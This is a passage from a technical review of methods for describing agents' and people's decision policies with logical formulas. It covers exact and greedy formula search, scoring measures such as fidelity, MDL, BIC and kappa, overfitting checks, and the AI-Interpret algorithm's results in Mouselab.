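This method differs from Logical Program Policies in three ways. It uses no prior or likelihood, because a formula either matches the target states exactly or fails. Each formula covers one action rather than the whole policy, and the algorithm guarantees that no shorter formula in the same form would match those states. The method suits a robot whose controller can be queried in any state, but works much less well for records of people. If a player stops in one state and carries on in another, and every predicate has the same value in both, no formula can match the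 record exactly.

The guarantee also takes a lot of computation. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the worst-case running time for n predicates as proportional to 3ⁿ / ln n. That is about 26,000 steps for 10 predicates, over a billion for 20, and about 10¹⁹ for the 41 basic Mouselab predicates, not counting the other 14,000 formed by combining them.

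Boggess and colleagues still use the algorithm, for teams of robots that each follow their own policy. To limit the computation, they use domain knowledge to pick the predicates relevant to a question before the search begins. They got answers in under a second with up to nine robots and 19 tasks. But even the shortest formula can be long, and in their largest warehouse setting the explanations listed 153 conditions. All were marked as things that *may* have to be true, because the robots worked so independently that the order of their tasks was seldom clear.

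Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2021), in *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation*, give up exactness instead. Their system gives advice to someone who is acting on a wrong picture of the world, such as a person leaving a burning building who doesn't know where the fires are. It has to describe the dangerous places using predicates the person understands. Tabrez and colleagues write the task as an integer program, a type of optimisation problem for which good commercial software exists. Each predicate j has a variable xⱼ that is 1 if the description includes it and 0 if not, and a cost cⱼ, such as the length of its phrase. The number uᵢⱼ is 1 if predicate j is true of state i. The core of the problem is then

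minimise Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ, subject to Σⱼ uᵢⱼxⱼ ≥ 1 for every target state i

The constraint requires at least one chosen predicate to cover each target state, but the predicates may cover other states too. A separate penalty discourages descriptions that cover the route the person ought to take, while covering any other extra states carries no penalty. In one example, two cells of the central hallway are on fire and no combination of predicates picks out exactly those two, so Quine–McCluskey finds no answer. The integer program returns "The center hallway is on fire", which overstates the danger but still gets the person out.

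Tabrez and colleagues report that the older approach took 60 to 120 seconds with 10 predicates, while theirs chose from nearly 10,000 in under 50 seconds. Part of the difference comes from computing the predicates' values in advance. The advantage is also smaller than it looks, because the integer program only joins predicates with OR. If a description needs "in the hallway AND near the exit", that combination must already be on the list, and a list of 10,000 can hold all the combinations of at most 13 basic predicates.

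### What greedy search gives up

A decision-tree learner such as the one in Logical Program Policies is *greedy*. It picks the test that best separates the accepted rows from the rejected ones, splits the rows by that test, and repeats this within each part. It never changes an earlier choice, which is why it can handle thousands of predicates. Finding the best tree of a given size is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

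Greedy search has trouble with predicates that are only informative together. Suppose a player opens end nodes until a −48 appears and middle nodes after that. The record has 40 rows, ten for each combination of node type and whether a −48 is in view, and half of the rows are positive. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a set of n rows is, equals n(1 − p₀² − p₁²), where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of negative and positive rows. For the whole record it is 40 × (1 − 0.25 − 0.25) = 20. Splitting by `is_leaf` gives two halves that each contain ten positive and ten negative rows, so the total is still 20. Splitting by whether a −48 is in view gives the same total.

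Suppose we add a predicate that is unrelated to the player's strategy but happens to be true of 11 positive and 9 negative rows. Splitting on it lowers the total to 19.8, so the greedy learner chooses it first. The learner then has to find the real rule separately in each half. The resulting formula has four groups of three predicates, when two groups of two would have been enough.

Adding the predicates one at a time gives Logical Program Policies some protection against an irrelevant one. If that predicate comes late in the list, the learner may already have found the short formula, and the prior will then keep the long one from replacing it. If it comes early, only the random seeds can help the learner find the short formula.

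The formulas that Silver and colleagues learned contain redundant tests. One group in the policy for Stop the Fall requires the clicked cell to be empty and not to be the green button, although an empty cell can't be a button. This happens because a path through a tree includes every test along it, even those that later tests make unnecessary. The best formula for Nim had 11 predicates, when six are enough.

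For a long time nobody could compute optimal trees for data sets of a realistic size, so it was unclear how much this matters in general. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, compared greedy and optimal learners on 109 data sets. On average, the optimal trees were both smaller and more accurate. More data did not close the gap. Without a limit on depth, greedy trees matched or even beat the optimal ones in accuracy as the data grew, but they remained much larger. In theory a greedy tree can be larger than the optimal one by any factor.

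A few unnecessary branches in a decision tree are harmless for many uses, but they are a more serious fault in a description that someone has to read, because the reader will look for a reason behind every condition. Switching to an optimal learner is not yet a simple fix. Van der Linden and colleagues could handle up to 100,000 rows, but they chose data sets with at most 50 features, some of which became several yes-or-no tests, and this is still far fewer than 14,206 predicates. An optimal learner would also have to optimise the right measure. Trees optimal for Gini impurity did worse on new data than trees optimal for accuracy, and neither measure is the same as the prior times the likelihood.

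Greedy search can also choose the predicates before anyone builds a rule. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (Bonet and Geffner, 2025) does this for planning problems such as stacking blocks, where the aim is a policy that solves every instance. Earlier methods used an exact solver to choose the predicates and the good moves together, and could handle a few hundred predicates at most. Bonet and Geffner take the good moves from example plans. For each pair of a good and a bad move, their algorithm lists the predicates that tell the two apart. The chosen set must include at least one predicate from every list, so the algorithm keeps adding the predicate that appears in the most uncovered lists relative to its complexity. This works with hundreds of thousands of predicates.

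The same idea applies to the Mouselab table in the last section, where a player opened the sibling of an end node. Leave out the equally good end node on another branch, so that three negative examples remain:

- `is_leaf` or the sibling test separates the player's choice from the middle node.
- `is_leaf`, `is_root` or the sibling test separates it from the node next to the start.
- `is_observed` or the sibling test separates it from the open end node.

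Suppose the sibling test costs 3, because it is a longer program, and the others cost 1 each. The algorithm takes `is_leaf` first, which settles two lists, and then `is_observed`. The resulting formula, `is_leaf and not(is_observed)`, has a total cost of 2, the lowest possible. If the sibling test cost 1.8 instead, it would settle all three lists alone at a lower total cost. But the algorithm would still start with `is_leaf`, which settles two lists per unit of cost against 1.67 for the sibling test, and so it would miss the lowest-cost formula.

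Bonet and Geffner also give up a second guarantee. Given enough time, the exact solver will find a policy that solves all the training problems if the predicates allow one. Their procedure may miss it, because it commits to particular example plans and a different set might have been easier to generalise.

Exact search can also follow greedy search. Silver and colleagues suggest pruning the learned formulas afterwards, and by then the vocabulary may be small enough for an exact method. With the 11 predicates of the Nim formula, Quine–McCluskey would need about 74,000 steps in the worst case. It could also remove padding like the green button if it were given the combinations of values that can't occur. For the 97 predicates of the Chase formula, the worst case is over 10⁴⁵ steps, so a formula that long would have to be left as it is or pruned by a rougher method.

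## Scoring coverage, fit and simplicity

A search returns the best formula it finds, even if that formula is poor. The score that guided the search only ranks formulas against each other, so a researcher needs other scores to judge whether that formula is good, and the common ones measure different things.

| Score | Formula | Question | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Cases where the rule applies and the behaviour occurs ÷ cases where the rule applies | When the rule applies, how often does the behaviour occur? | Decisions |
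| Coverage | Cases where the rule applies and the behaviour occurs ÷ cases where the behaviour occurs | How much of the behaviour does the rule account for? | Decisions |
| Fidelity | Cases where rule and policy choose the same action ÷ all cases | How often do the two agree? | Decisions or states |
| Likelihood per decision | Nth root of the product of the probabilities the rule gives to N recorded actions | How well does the rule predict each choice? | Decisions |
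| Return ratio | Average return of the rule ÷ average return of the policy | How well would the rule do in the policy's place? | Episodes, i.e. whole rounds |
| Length or depth | Number of predicates, or size of the largest AND group | How much does a reader have to take in? | Predicates |

### One hundred parcels

Suppose a customs officer handled 100 parcels, inspecting 60 and letting 40 through. A search proposes the rule "inspect a parcel if it comes from abroad and has no invoice". Fifty parcels fit that description, and the officer inspected 45 of them. The rule's precision is 45/50, or 0.90, and its coverage of the inspections is 45/60, or 0.75. Of the 50 parcels that don't fit, the officer inspected 15 and let 35 through. The rule therefore matches the officer's decision on 45 + 35 = 80 of the 100 parcels, an overall agreement of 0.80.

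Dropping the condition about the invoice gives a broader rule, and adding a condition about weight gives a narrower one.

| Inspect if the parcel is... | Parcels that fit | Of these, inspected | Precision | Coverage | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from abroad | 80 | 58 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| from abroad, without invoice | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| from abroad, without invoice, heavy | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
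| any parcel at all | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The narrow rule would score highest on precision alone, but so would a rule that fits one inspected parcel and nothing else. On coverage alone, "inspect everything" would score highest. Agreement counts both kinds of mistake together, so it doesn't show which kind a rule makes. The last two rules both have an agreement of 0.60, although the narrow one misses 40 inspections and the other predicts 40 that never happened.

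### Which cases count, and how much

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, define fidelity as a sum over states.

F = (1/|S|) Σₛ 1[rule(s) = policy(s)]

The bracket equals 1 if the two choose the same action in state s and 0 if they don't. The result depends on what goes into S. Every Mouselab round starts in the same state, with all twelve nodes hidden, so that state occurs 5,400 times in the main data set. A rule that gets the opening click wrong makes 5,400 errors if S lists every visit, but only one if S lists each distinct state once.

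Counting whole rounds is stricter than counting single decisions. If a rule predicts 95% of decisions and its errors are independent, it gets every decision right in only about 81% of four-decision rounds. In their study of people, Skirzyński and colleagues report precision as the share of discovered strategies that match a strategy found by hand, which does not measure how many clicks a rule gets right.

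Averages also hide errors in rare cases. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) gives the example of a trading policy that earns most of its profit at the few moments when prices move sharply. Suppose 10 of 1,000 recorded decisions come from such moments, and a simple rule gets those 10 wrong and the other 990 right. Its fidelity is 99%, but if each of the 10 counts 100 times as much as an ordinary decision, it falls to 990/1,990, or just under 50%.

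Researchers have to choose those weights. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) multiplies each squared difference between the original and distilled policies' actions by a weight that depends on the return that followed.

L = (1/M) Σᵢ ω(gᵢ)(aᵢ − âᵢ)²

Here aᵢ is the original policy's action in the i-th of M recorded states, âᵢ is the simpler policy's action, gᵢ is the return and ω turns returns into weights. Weighting by return can give a high weight to decisions that make no difference, because a turbine may get a high return in good wind whatever the controller does. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* instead uses the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same state. For a person's habits, neither weighting is obviously right, because a habit that doesn't affect the outcome is still part of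 what the person does. It is probably safest to report the rare cases separately.

### Exceptions and error rates

The loose rule `not(is_observed)`, or "click any hidden node", has nearly perfect coverage in Mouselab, and only its low likelihood shows how uninformative it is.

But a rule's likelihood falls to 0 if it forbids even one observed click. For example, 20 Mouselab rounds might open with 19 clicks on end nodes and one on a middle node. Ignoring the option of stopping, the running rule forbids the middle-node click, so its likelihood is 0, the same as for a rule that got all 20 wrong. The rule "click any hidden node" beats it with a tiny likelihood of (1/12)²⁰.

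The usual repair is to assume that the player sometimes breaks the rule. Skirzyński and colleagues mix two policies:

p(a | s) = (1 − ε) × follow(a | s) + ε × break(a | s)

"Follow" chooses evenly among the actions the rule permits, "break" chooses evenly among those it forbids, and ε is the error rate, estimated from the data. In the example, the best estimate is 1/20, the share of clicks that broke the rule. Each end node then has a probability of 0.95/6 and each inner node 0.05/6. The record is now about 20,000 times as probable under the running rule as under "click any hidden node", and the likelihood per decision is 0.137 compared with 0.083.

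Silver and colleagues use a slightly different version, in which the player acts entirely at random with probability ε:

p(a | s) = (1 − ε) × π(a | s) + ε/|A|

where |A| is the number of possible actions. A random click may land on an end node by luck, so the same 20 clicks give an ε of 0.1 instead of 0.05. An error rate therefore means little unless the author states which version it belongs to.

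Silver and colleagues tested their version on Nim with three sets of demonstrations. One was perfect, one had a random action 20% of the time, and one had a click on a random matchstick 20% of the time, which is enough to lose the game. With ε at 0, the search found no policy consistent with the noisy demonstrations. With a large ε, it settled on rules that were too simple and treated everything else as noise. A tiny ε above zero worked consistently well, although the true rate in the noisy sets was 0.2. They concluded that the main benefit of a nonzero ε is that it keeps the search from discarding rules that almost fit, so an ε chosen to make the search work is a poor estimate of how often a player makes mistakes.

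The error model also assumes that exceptions have no pattern, which is often false. When the running rule describes the optimal Mouselab player, the exceptions are the backward steps after a tie. A fitted ε would count these steps as slips. That they all happen in the same kind of state cannot be seen from the score, so someone has to inspect them.

### Same return, different choices

Two Mouselab players might both open end nodes until a 48 appears, one working from left to right and the other from right to left. The tree is symmetrical and the values are independent, so their expected returns are identical and the return ratio is exactly 1. In the states that the left-to-right player reaches, the two agree on when to stop, but they choose the same click only when a single end node is left unopened. Overall, they agree on about 29% of decisions in those states.

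A clear gap in return proves that two policies differ somewhere, because policies that always choose alike must get the same return. However, a return ratio near 1 is not evidence of fidelity.

Qian and colleagues found that fidelity and return ranked two models in opposite order in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. They trained a neural network with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and fitted simpler models to its decisions. A decision tree agreed with the network in 78.0% of states and achieved 45.6% of its return. A logistic regression, which computes a probability for each action from a weighted sum of the state's features, agreed in 73.0% of states and achieved 198.4% of the network's return. The network played poorly, so a model could get a higher return by choosing different actions. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with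 RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports similar cases from two Atari games, with poor play at 82.9% fidelity and superior play at 54.7%.

A copy can have high fidelity to the original policy and still earn a low return because mistakes add up. One wrong engine burst can put the lander in a position the original policy never reached, and a fidelity score computed on the original's states does not measure what the copy will do there.

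Qian and colleagues use return as their main measure and fidelity as a secondary one. That suits a replacement for the network, but the tree describes the network better, even though it is wrong in more than a fifth of states.

A ratio is also a poor test when the policy under study earns very little. Skirzyński and colleagues give the example of a person who earns R when the optimal player earns 100R. A formula that earns 50R passes any test that requires at least some share of the person's return, but it describes a much better player. For human data, they therefore divide the difference between the two returns by the optimal return, which here gives (50R − R)/100R, or 0.49. This measure detects the mismatch, though it would still give a perfect score of 0 to the left-to-right and right-to-left players.

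### Paying for length

A longer rule can usually fit a record at least as well as a shorter one, because its extra conditions can account for exceptions. Choosing between them requires deciding how much better the fit must be to justify a given increase in length.

*Minimum description length* measures both in bits. It scores a rule by the length of the message needed to send the officer's decisions to someone who already has the list of parcels and the vocabulary. The message contains the rule and corrections for its mistakes, and the best rule gives the shortest whole message.

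total = bits for the rule + bits for the exceptions

Naming one of V predicates takes log₂ V bits, plus one bit for whether it has a NOT in front. Correcting a rule's errors over n decisions takes about n × [−ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)] bits, where ε is the rule's error rate. Without a rule, sending 100 decisions split 60–40 takes 97.1 bits. The table leaves out small terms that hardly differ between the rules, and the last column assumes a longer record with the same proportions.

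| Rule | 41 predicates, 100 decisions | 14,206 predicates, 100 decisions | 14,206 predicates, 300 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 97.1 | 97.1 | 291.3 |
| From abroad | 85.9 | **94.3** | 253.3 |
| From abroad, without invoice | **84.9** | 101.8 | **246.2** |
| From abroad, without invoice, heavy | 116.2 | 141.5 | 335.7 |

The two-condition rule scores best by a narrow margin when the language has 41 predicates. With the 14,206 predicates of the Mouselab language, the same rule, still at 80% agreement, scores worse than no rule at all, and only a longer record would justify its second condition. The score Silver and colleagues use in their search works the same way. It is the prior times the likelihood, and taking −log₂ turns that product into a sum of bits. The Nim predicate with a probability of 0.0039 adds 8 bits to the sum.

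The *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) is more common in psychology. Lower values are better.

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here L is the likelihood of the data, n the number of data points and k the number of parameters fitted to them. If ε is the only parameter, the two-condition rule scores 104.7, the broader rule 114.8 and no rule 139.2. If every predicate also counts as a parameter, the first two scores become 113.9 and 119.4, so the two-condition rule still has the best score. This would be true with any vocabulary, because the formula has no term for the number of predicates the search could choose from. With 100 decisions, the BIC penalty is equivalent to 3.3 bits per parameter, while specifying a predicate from the large Mouselab language takes 14.8 bits.

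Another reason BIC suits programs poorly is that its penalty depends only on the number of fitted parameters and the amount of data. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that predict how people and AI models play rock-paper-scissors. All their programs had the same number of fitted parameters and the same amount of data, so BIC would have given a three-line program and a three-page one the same penalty. They instead used Halstead effort, a software engineering measure that estimates how hard code is to understand from its total and distinct operators and operands. They also didn't set a fixed weight for simplicity against fit. Their search keeps the programs that no other program beats on both, and from these they picked the simplest of the best-fitting ones.

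In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) use BIC to score programs with different numbers of parameters, such as learning rates. They fit the parameters to the first half of each participant's trials and compute BIC on the second half. This arguably penalises complexity twice, since needless parameters already tend to worsen predictions on new trials.

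All measures of length depend on the vocabulary. If someone added a predicate called `is_what_this_player_clicks`, every strategy could be written in one word. Depth and total length also measure different kinds of effort. A decision tree five tests deep can contain 31 tests, and a reader needs at most five of them to predict one decision but all 31 to know the whole rule. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) translates different kinds of policy into one programming language so they can be compared, then automatically estimates how hard it would be for a person to work out an action by hand.

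The search method can also affect program length. LeGris and colleagues found that programs for people's wrong answers to grid puzzles were 19.1% shorter than the correct solutions to the 400 training puzzles. Their method edits a correct program and deletes the lines that no longer matter, so it can never make a program longer. They therefore ran it on correct answers too, and those programs were 5.2% shorter. Only the remaining 13.9 percentage points are evidence that people's mistaken rules are simpler than the correct ones.

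### What chance would score

The two-condition rule's agreement of 0.80 is only 0.20 higher than that of "inspect everything". Cohen's kappa, a common correction for chance agreement, subtracts the agreement expected if the rule picked the same number of parcels at random, then divides by the largest possible improvement over that level. The two-condition rule picks half the parcels, so random picking would agree 50% of the time, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.60. The narrow rule and "inspect everything" both have a raw agreement of 0.60, but the narrow rule has a kappa of 0.29 and "inspect everything" has a kappa of 0.

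In an extreme case, one of the networks Qian and colleagues trained on the game Ms. Pac-Man always took the same action. Every simple model copied it perfectly, and the researchers discarded the result as uninformative.

Likelihoods and BIC values need a baseline too. In rock-paper-scissors, random play gives each move a probability of 1/3, and Wang and colleagues use this as their lowest baseline. They also fitted a recurrent neural network, which is hard to read but very flexible, to estimate how predictable the players are. A rule that predicts 45% of moves is excellent if the best available model predicts 46%. In one of the tasks Kwon and colleagues studied, participants chose among three options 90 times. Guessing on the last 45 trials gives a BIC of about 99. An established learning model scored 76.1, about 23 points better than guessing, and the best group of discovered programs averaged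 70.6, a further improvement of only 5.5 points.

### Lucky rules

When a record is short, some predicates will fit it by luck. Suppose a record has ten yes-or-no decisions, and each of 14,206 predicates is true or false at random. Each predicate has a 1/1,024 chance of matching all ten decisions, so about 14 will match perfectly, and another 14 will match with a NOT in front. On a record of 20 decisions, split evenly between yes and no, a single predicate is unlikely to fit perfectly. But there are about 800 million ways to join two predicates or their negations by AND or OR, and about 43 of these would fit perfectly. Real predicates are related to one another and to the task, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

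Longer records don't remove the problem when the fit is imperfect. On 100 decisions, a random predicate agrees about 50 times, but the best of the 14,206 predicates and their negations will probably agree about 70 times by chance alone. That would beat "inspect everything" by ten points.

When a record of behaviour is small, repeated searches can produce different formulas. Skirzyński and colleagues ran AI-Interpret ten times on each record of optimal play in four versions of Mouselab. With 64 or 128 rounds, all ten runs on a record gave the same formula. With eight rounds, all ten runs gave different formulas in two of the four versions, though some of these may describe the same behaviour in different words. In one of those two versions, the ten formulas earned 91% of the optimal return on average, compared with 75% for the single formula found from 64 rounds, so a high return does not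 show that the data were sufficient to identify a single rule.

The standard protection is to score a rule on decisions that were not used to find it, where a predicate that fit by luck will do no better than chance. What to hold out depends on the question. Kwon and colleagues hold out each participant's later trials during the search, which tests whether a program predicts the same person later on. They compute the final score on participants left out of the search entirely, which tests whether the program applies to other people. Splitting single decisions at random is a weaker test than either, because clicks from the same round would end up in both the search data and the test data.

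Held-out scores can also become inflated when they are used to choose among many rules. If a researcher tries 1,000 rules that are no better than a coin flip on 30 held-out decisions, two or three of them will probably get at least 23 right, or 77%. Picking the rule with the best held-out score therefore inflates that score again, so the final score has to come from a third set of decisions.

A program that reads the choice it is supposed to predict is right every time, on new participants as well as old. Before scoring, Kwon and colleagues reject programs that use the current choice, and they corrupt later trials to check that earlier predictions stay the same. They also ban negative list positions in the code, because in Python position −1 is the last entry, so the prediction for the first trial could depend on the final one.

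Another check tests the whole search. The researcher shuffles the recorded choices among the situations, which destroys any real connection between them, and runs the search again from the beginning. Repeating this many times shows how well the rules it finds can fit by chance. If shuffled records regularly produce rules with 70% agreement, a rule with 72% agreement on the real record deserves little confidence, even if it sounds sensible.

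## Describing part of the behaviour when no simple rule fits it all

A few decisions that no short formula captures can make Logical Program Policies fail on a whole record. AI-Interpret, the algorithm that Skirzyński and colleagues built around this search method, sets decisions aside until a short formula fits the rest.

### What the algorithm looks for

Let D be the demonstrations, π the policy that produced them, f a formula and π_f the policy that follows f. J is the average return of a policy. AI-Interpret tries to

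maximise the number of (s, a) in D with f(s, a) = 1, subject to depth(f) ≤ d and J(π_f) ≥ α × J(π)

The depth of a formula is that of the matching decision tree.

The condition on return is there because a formula can fit part of a record perfectly and still be useless. For example, the optimal Mouselab player makes backward steps when end nodes tie for best. The formula "once all six end nodes are open, open a node that leads to a tied one" might fit those steps without error. But it permits no click at the start of a round, so a player who had only this formula would stop at once and earn 0 on average.

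Trying every possible way of leaving decisions out is hopeless. Sixty-four rounds of optimal play contain roughly 290 decisions, which have about 10⁸⁷ subsets. AI-Interpret therefore sorts the decisions into groups and drops whole groups:

1. Turn each decision into a row of zeros and ones, with one column per predicate.
2. Sort similar rows into N clusters, and ignore any cluster that holds less than 2.5% of the decisions.
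3. Run Logical Program Policies on each cluster alone. Score the cluster by the posterior probability of its best formula times its size.
4. Run Logical Program Policies on all the remaining clusters together, allowing longer and longer AND groups up to the limit d.
5. If this produces a formula, simulate 100,000 rounds to estimate its return. Stop if the return is at least the share α of the original policy's.
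6. Otherwise remove the cluster with the lowest score and go back to step 4.

In step 4, the search fits formulas to 70% of the decisions and checks them on the other 30%. It draws both parts from the clusters so that no kind of decision ends up in only one part by chance.

### Sorting the decisions

For step 2, Skirzyński and colleagues use UPGMA, a clustering procedure from the 1950s. It starts with every row as its own cluster and keeps merging the two closest clusters. The distance between two rows is the number of columns in which they differ, and the distance between two clusters is the average distance over all pairs of rows with one row from each cluster.

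Here are four clicks by an optimal player, with four of the predicates:

| Click | `is_leaf` | `is_root` | `are_leaves_observed` | `is_previous_observed_sibling` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: end node, at the start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: the sibling of that end node | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C: middle node, after a tie | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D: node next to the start, after a tie | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A and B differ in one column, and so do C and D, so these pairs merge first. The distances between the pairs are 2 (A to C), 3 (A to D), 3 (B to C) and 4 (B to D), which average 3. If the procedure stops before merging the two pairs, one cluster contains the search for a 48 and the other contains the tie-breaking, even though the input didn't label these as different activities.

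With 14,206 columns the result is less tidy, because every column counts equally. If the grammar generates thousands of predicates about a node's depth and only a few about ties, the algorithm will treat clicks at the same depth as similar even when the player made them for different reasons. The vocabulary therefore affects both which decisions the algorithm can drop together and what the final formula can contain.

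The score in step 3 favours large clusters, so behaviour can be dropped just because it is rare. A cluster of 200 decisions whose best formula has a posterior of 0.6 scores 120. A cluster of 20 decisions whose best formula has a posterior of 0.9 scores 18, so it is dropped first even though it is easier to describe.

AI-Interpret can also discard data it could have kept, because of the order in which it removes clusters. Suppose no formula can fit the fifth cluster from the bottom, but the others cause no problem. AI-Interpret removes the four clusters below it first and doesn't put them back. The score also can't detect conflicts between clusters, because it rates each one alone. Two clusters may each have a simple formula but need too deep a tree when combined. So the algorithm finds a part of the record it can describe, but not necessarily the largest such part.

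### The settings

Skirzyński and colleagues set α to 0.7 and the maximum depth to 5. They also allowed a tolerance of 0.025 when comparing returns.

They chose the number of clusters with an elbow heuristic, which tries a range of values and picks one after which extra clusters bring little improvement. It gave 18 clusters for two of their games and 23 for a third. Since several values can look like an elbow, the procedure produced four candidate trees per game. They kept the tree with the fewest nodes, or the shallowest of those tied for fewest.

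A return share of 0.7 is a weak test in the running example. The formula `not(is_observed)` permits every click the optimal player makes. A player who followed it would open all twelve nodes, lose 12 points, and then take the best route. The best of six end nodes is worth 43 points on average, so this player earns at least 31, more than three-quarters of the optimal 39.97. But the formula also permits clicks that are worse than the optimal player's. The fitting step uses these as negative examples to reject loose formulas, so the return test adds little.

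For data from people, Skirzyński and colleagues instead limit the gap between the formula's return and the person's to 0.2 of the optimal return, or 8 points. As printed, the gap is the formula's return minus the person's, so a formula with a far lower return than the person's would have a negative gap and meet the limit. Presumably they mean the absolute difference.

### Does dropping clusters help?

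To find out, Skirzyński and colleagues ran AI-Interpret on optimal play in four versions of Mouselab. In the first, the stakes grow with distance, as in the running example. In the second they shrink, with the 48s next to the start. In the third, the "constant" version, every node holds −10, −5, 5 or 10. In the fourth, the stakes grow less steeply than in the first, with maximums of 2, 10 and 20 on the three levels. Each version had records of 8, 64 and 128 rounds, making 12 problems in all, and they ran each method ten times on each problem.

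They compared it with Logical Program Policies run on the whole record and with a version they call Binary-Interpret, which also drops data but chooses what to drop at random. When the search fails, Binary-Interpret discards half of the demonstrations and tries again. When the search succeeds, Binary-Interpret puts some back.

| Version | Whole record: runs that found a rule | Random halving: runs that found a rule | AI-Interpret: runs that found a rule | AI-Interpret: share of optimal return |
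|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing stakes | 18 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 98.9% |
| Shrinking stakes | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 94.1% |
| Constant stakes | 6 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 80.3% |
| Gently growing stakes | 1 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 75.8% |
| All | 26 of 120 | 40 of 120 | 120 of 120 | 87.3% |

(The summary row that Skirzyński and colleagues print gives success rates of 26.67% and 37.5% for the two simpler methods. The twelve rows above it average 21.7% and 33.3%, which match the counts here.)

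The simpler methods had low mean returns, at 19.5% of the optimum for the unmodified search on the whole record and 31.1% for random halving, mainly because a failed run counts as a player who never clicks and earns 0. Successful runs averaged about 90% for the unmodified search and about 93% for random halving, slightly more than AI-Interpret. This comparison favours the simpler methods, because most of their successes came in the easiest version. Still, AI-Interpret's advantage is that it reliably finds a rule, and there is little sign that its rules are better than the ones the other methods occasionally find.

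The unmodified search did worse with more data. It succeeded in 15 of 40 runs with 8 rounds, 7 of 40 with 64 and 4 of 40 with 128. This happens because one formula must permit every step in the record, and a longer record is more likely to include a step that is hard to fit. If such steps occur in 13% of rounds, as ties do in the running example, a record of 8 rounds has about a one-in-three chance of containing none, while a record of 64 rounds has about a 1 in 7,000 chance.

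Random halving doesn't solve this. If 8 of 64 rounds contain an awkward step, a random half of the rounds has less than a 1 in 256 chance of missing all eight, whereas clustering can group the awkward steps and remove them together. The clearest evidence comes from the 64- and 128-round problems outside the growing-stakes version, where the unmodified search found a rule in none of 60 runs, random halving in 5 and AI-Interpret in all 60. The 8-round problems provide little evidence about halving because its results there match the unmodified search's, probably because it was set to stop before it could halve so small a record.

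### The rules it found

Skirzyński and colleagues then took one rule fitted to 64 rounds from each of three versions and turned each rule into a flowchart for people to follow. Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues later rewrote such flowcharts as step-by-step instructions in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (2022).

| Version | Rule | Return | Optimal return |
|---|---|---|---|
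| Growing stakes | Open end nodes until a 48 appears, then stop | 39.17 | 39.97 |
| Shrinking stakes | Open the three nodes next to the start, then stop | 28.47 | 30.14 |
| Constant stakes | Open first- and second-level nodes on the most promising route until a 10 appears. Then open the two end nodes beyond it. Stop if the best route passes through the 10, otherwise go back to the first two levels | 7.03 | 9.33 |

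They describe all three as almost as good as the optimal strategy. This is fair for the first two, which earn 98% and 94% of the optimum, but the third earns only 75% and is also the longest. In that version, no level matters much more than the others, so a good player has to keep comparing whole routes, which a shallow tree can't describe compactly.

The rule for shrinking stakes is simple enough that one can work out what it omits. The best of the three nodes is worth 31.5 points on average, and opening them costs 3, so the rule should earn 28.5, as it does in the simulations. A player who also stopped on finding a 48 would make 2.3 clicks on average instead of 3 and earn 29.2. Opening one end node on the chosen route adds another half point. The click costs 1 point but brings in 1.5 on average, because the player can take a positive value (2 or 4) and go to the sibling node if the value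 is negative. Most of the remaining gap to 30.14 comes from breaking ties between the nodes next to the start.

These conditions look fairly ordinary. "Stop at a 48" is a condition in the rule for growing stakes, and the Mouselab language has a predicate for nodes on the best route. The flowchart doesn't show whether the search couldn't fit these conditions in, or found them in another candidate that lost because it had more nodes. Someone who saw only the flowchart would conclude that the optimal player always opens exactly three nodes, which is wrong in most rounds.

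### How much of the record the rules describe

AI-Interpret kept an average of 59.4% of decisions for fitting, a share called the support. Average support across the four versions of the game ranged from 48.6% to 83.8%. Each version had the same number of runs, so the other two averages must lie between 48.6% and about 57%. In three of the four versions, then, AI-Interpret fitted the rule to roughly half of the player's decisions.

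A formula fitted to half the decisions may also be true of many in the other half, so its support can be lower than its coverage. The running rule, which goes wrong only after ties, is probably an example. If the optimal player makes two backward clicks in each round with a tie, those clicks make up about 7% of the total, and the rule is true of the other 93%. No version had an average support close to 93%, so AI-Interpret seems to have set aside many decisions that its rule describes correctly. We would expect this if it drops small clusters before it reaches the one that doesn't fit the rule.

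A support of 59.4% means that the rules were not checked against the other 40% or so of the behaviour during fitting. They aren't necessarily wrong about it, and someone should check afterwards by running the finished formula over the whole record, which takes seconds.

### The case for and against leaving decisions out

Skirzyński and colleagues argue that a description need not capture everything a policy does. A computer-optimised policy contains rare, idiosyncratic behaviour, some of which cannot be expressed in the vocabulary or would need a much larger tree. They wanted rules that people could carry out, and a rule with a clause for every oddity would be too hard to follow. The return condition limits what a description can leave out, because a formula that omitted the decisions that earned most of the points would not meet the condition.

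This is a good argument when the description is meant as a decision aid. The optimal player's backward steps are worth about a quarter of a point per round, and a person who had to learn an extra clause for them might well lose more than that through mistakes. But even in a decision aid, the omitted behaviour should be rare, so the argument suits the growing-stakes version much better than the versions in which half the decisions were left out.

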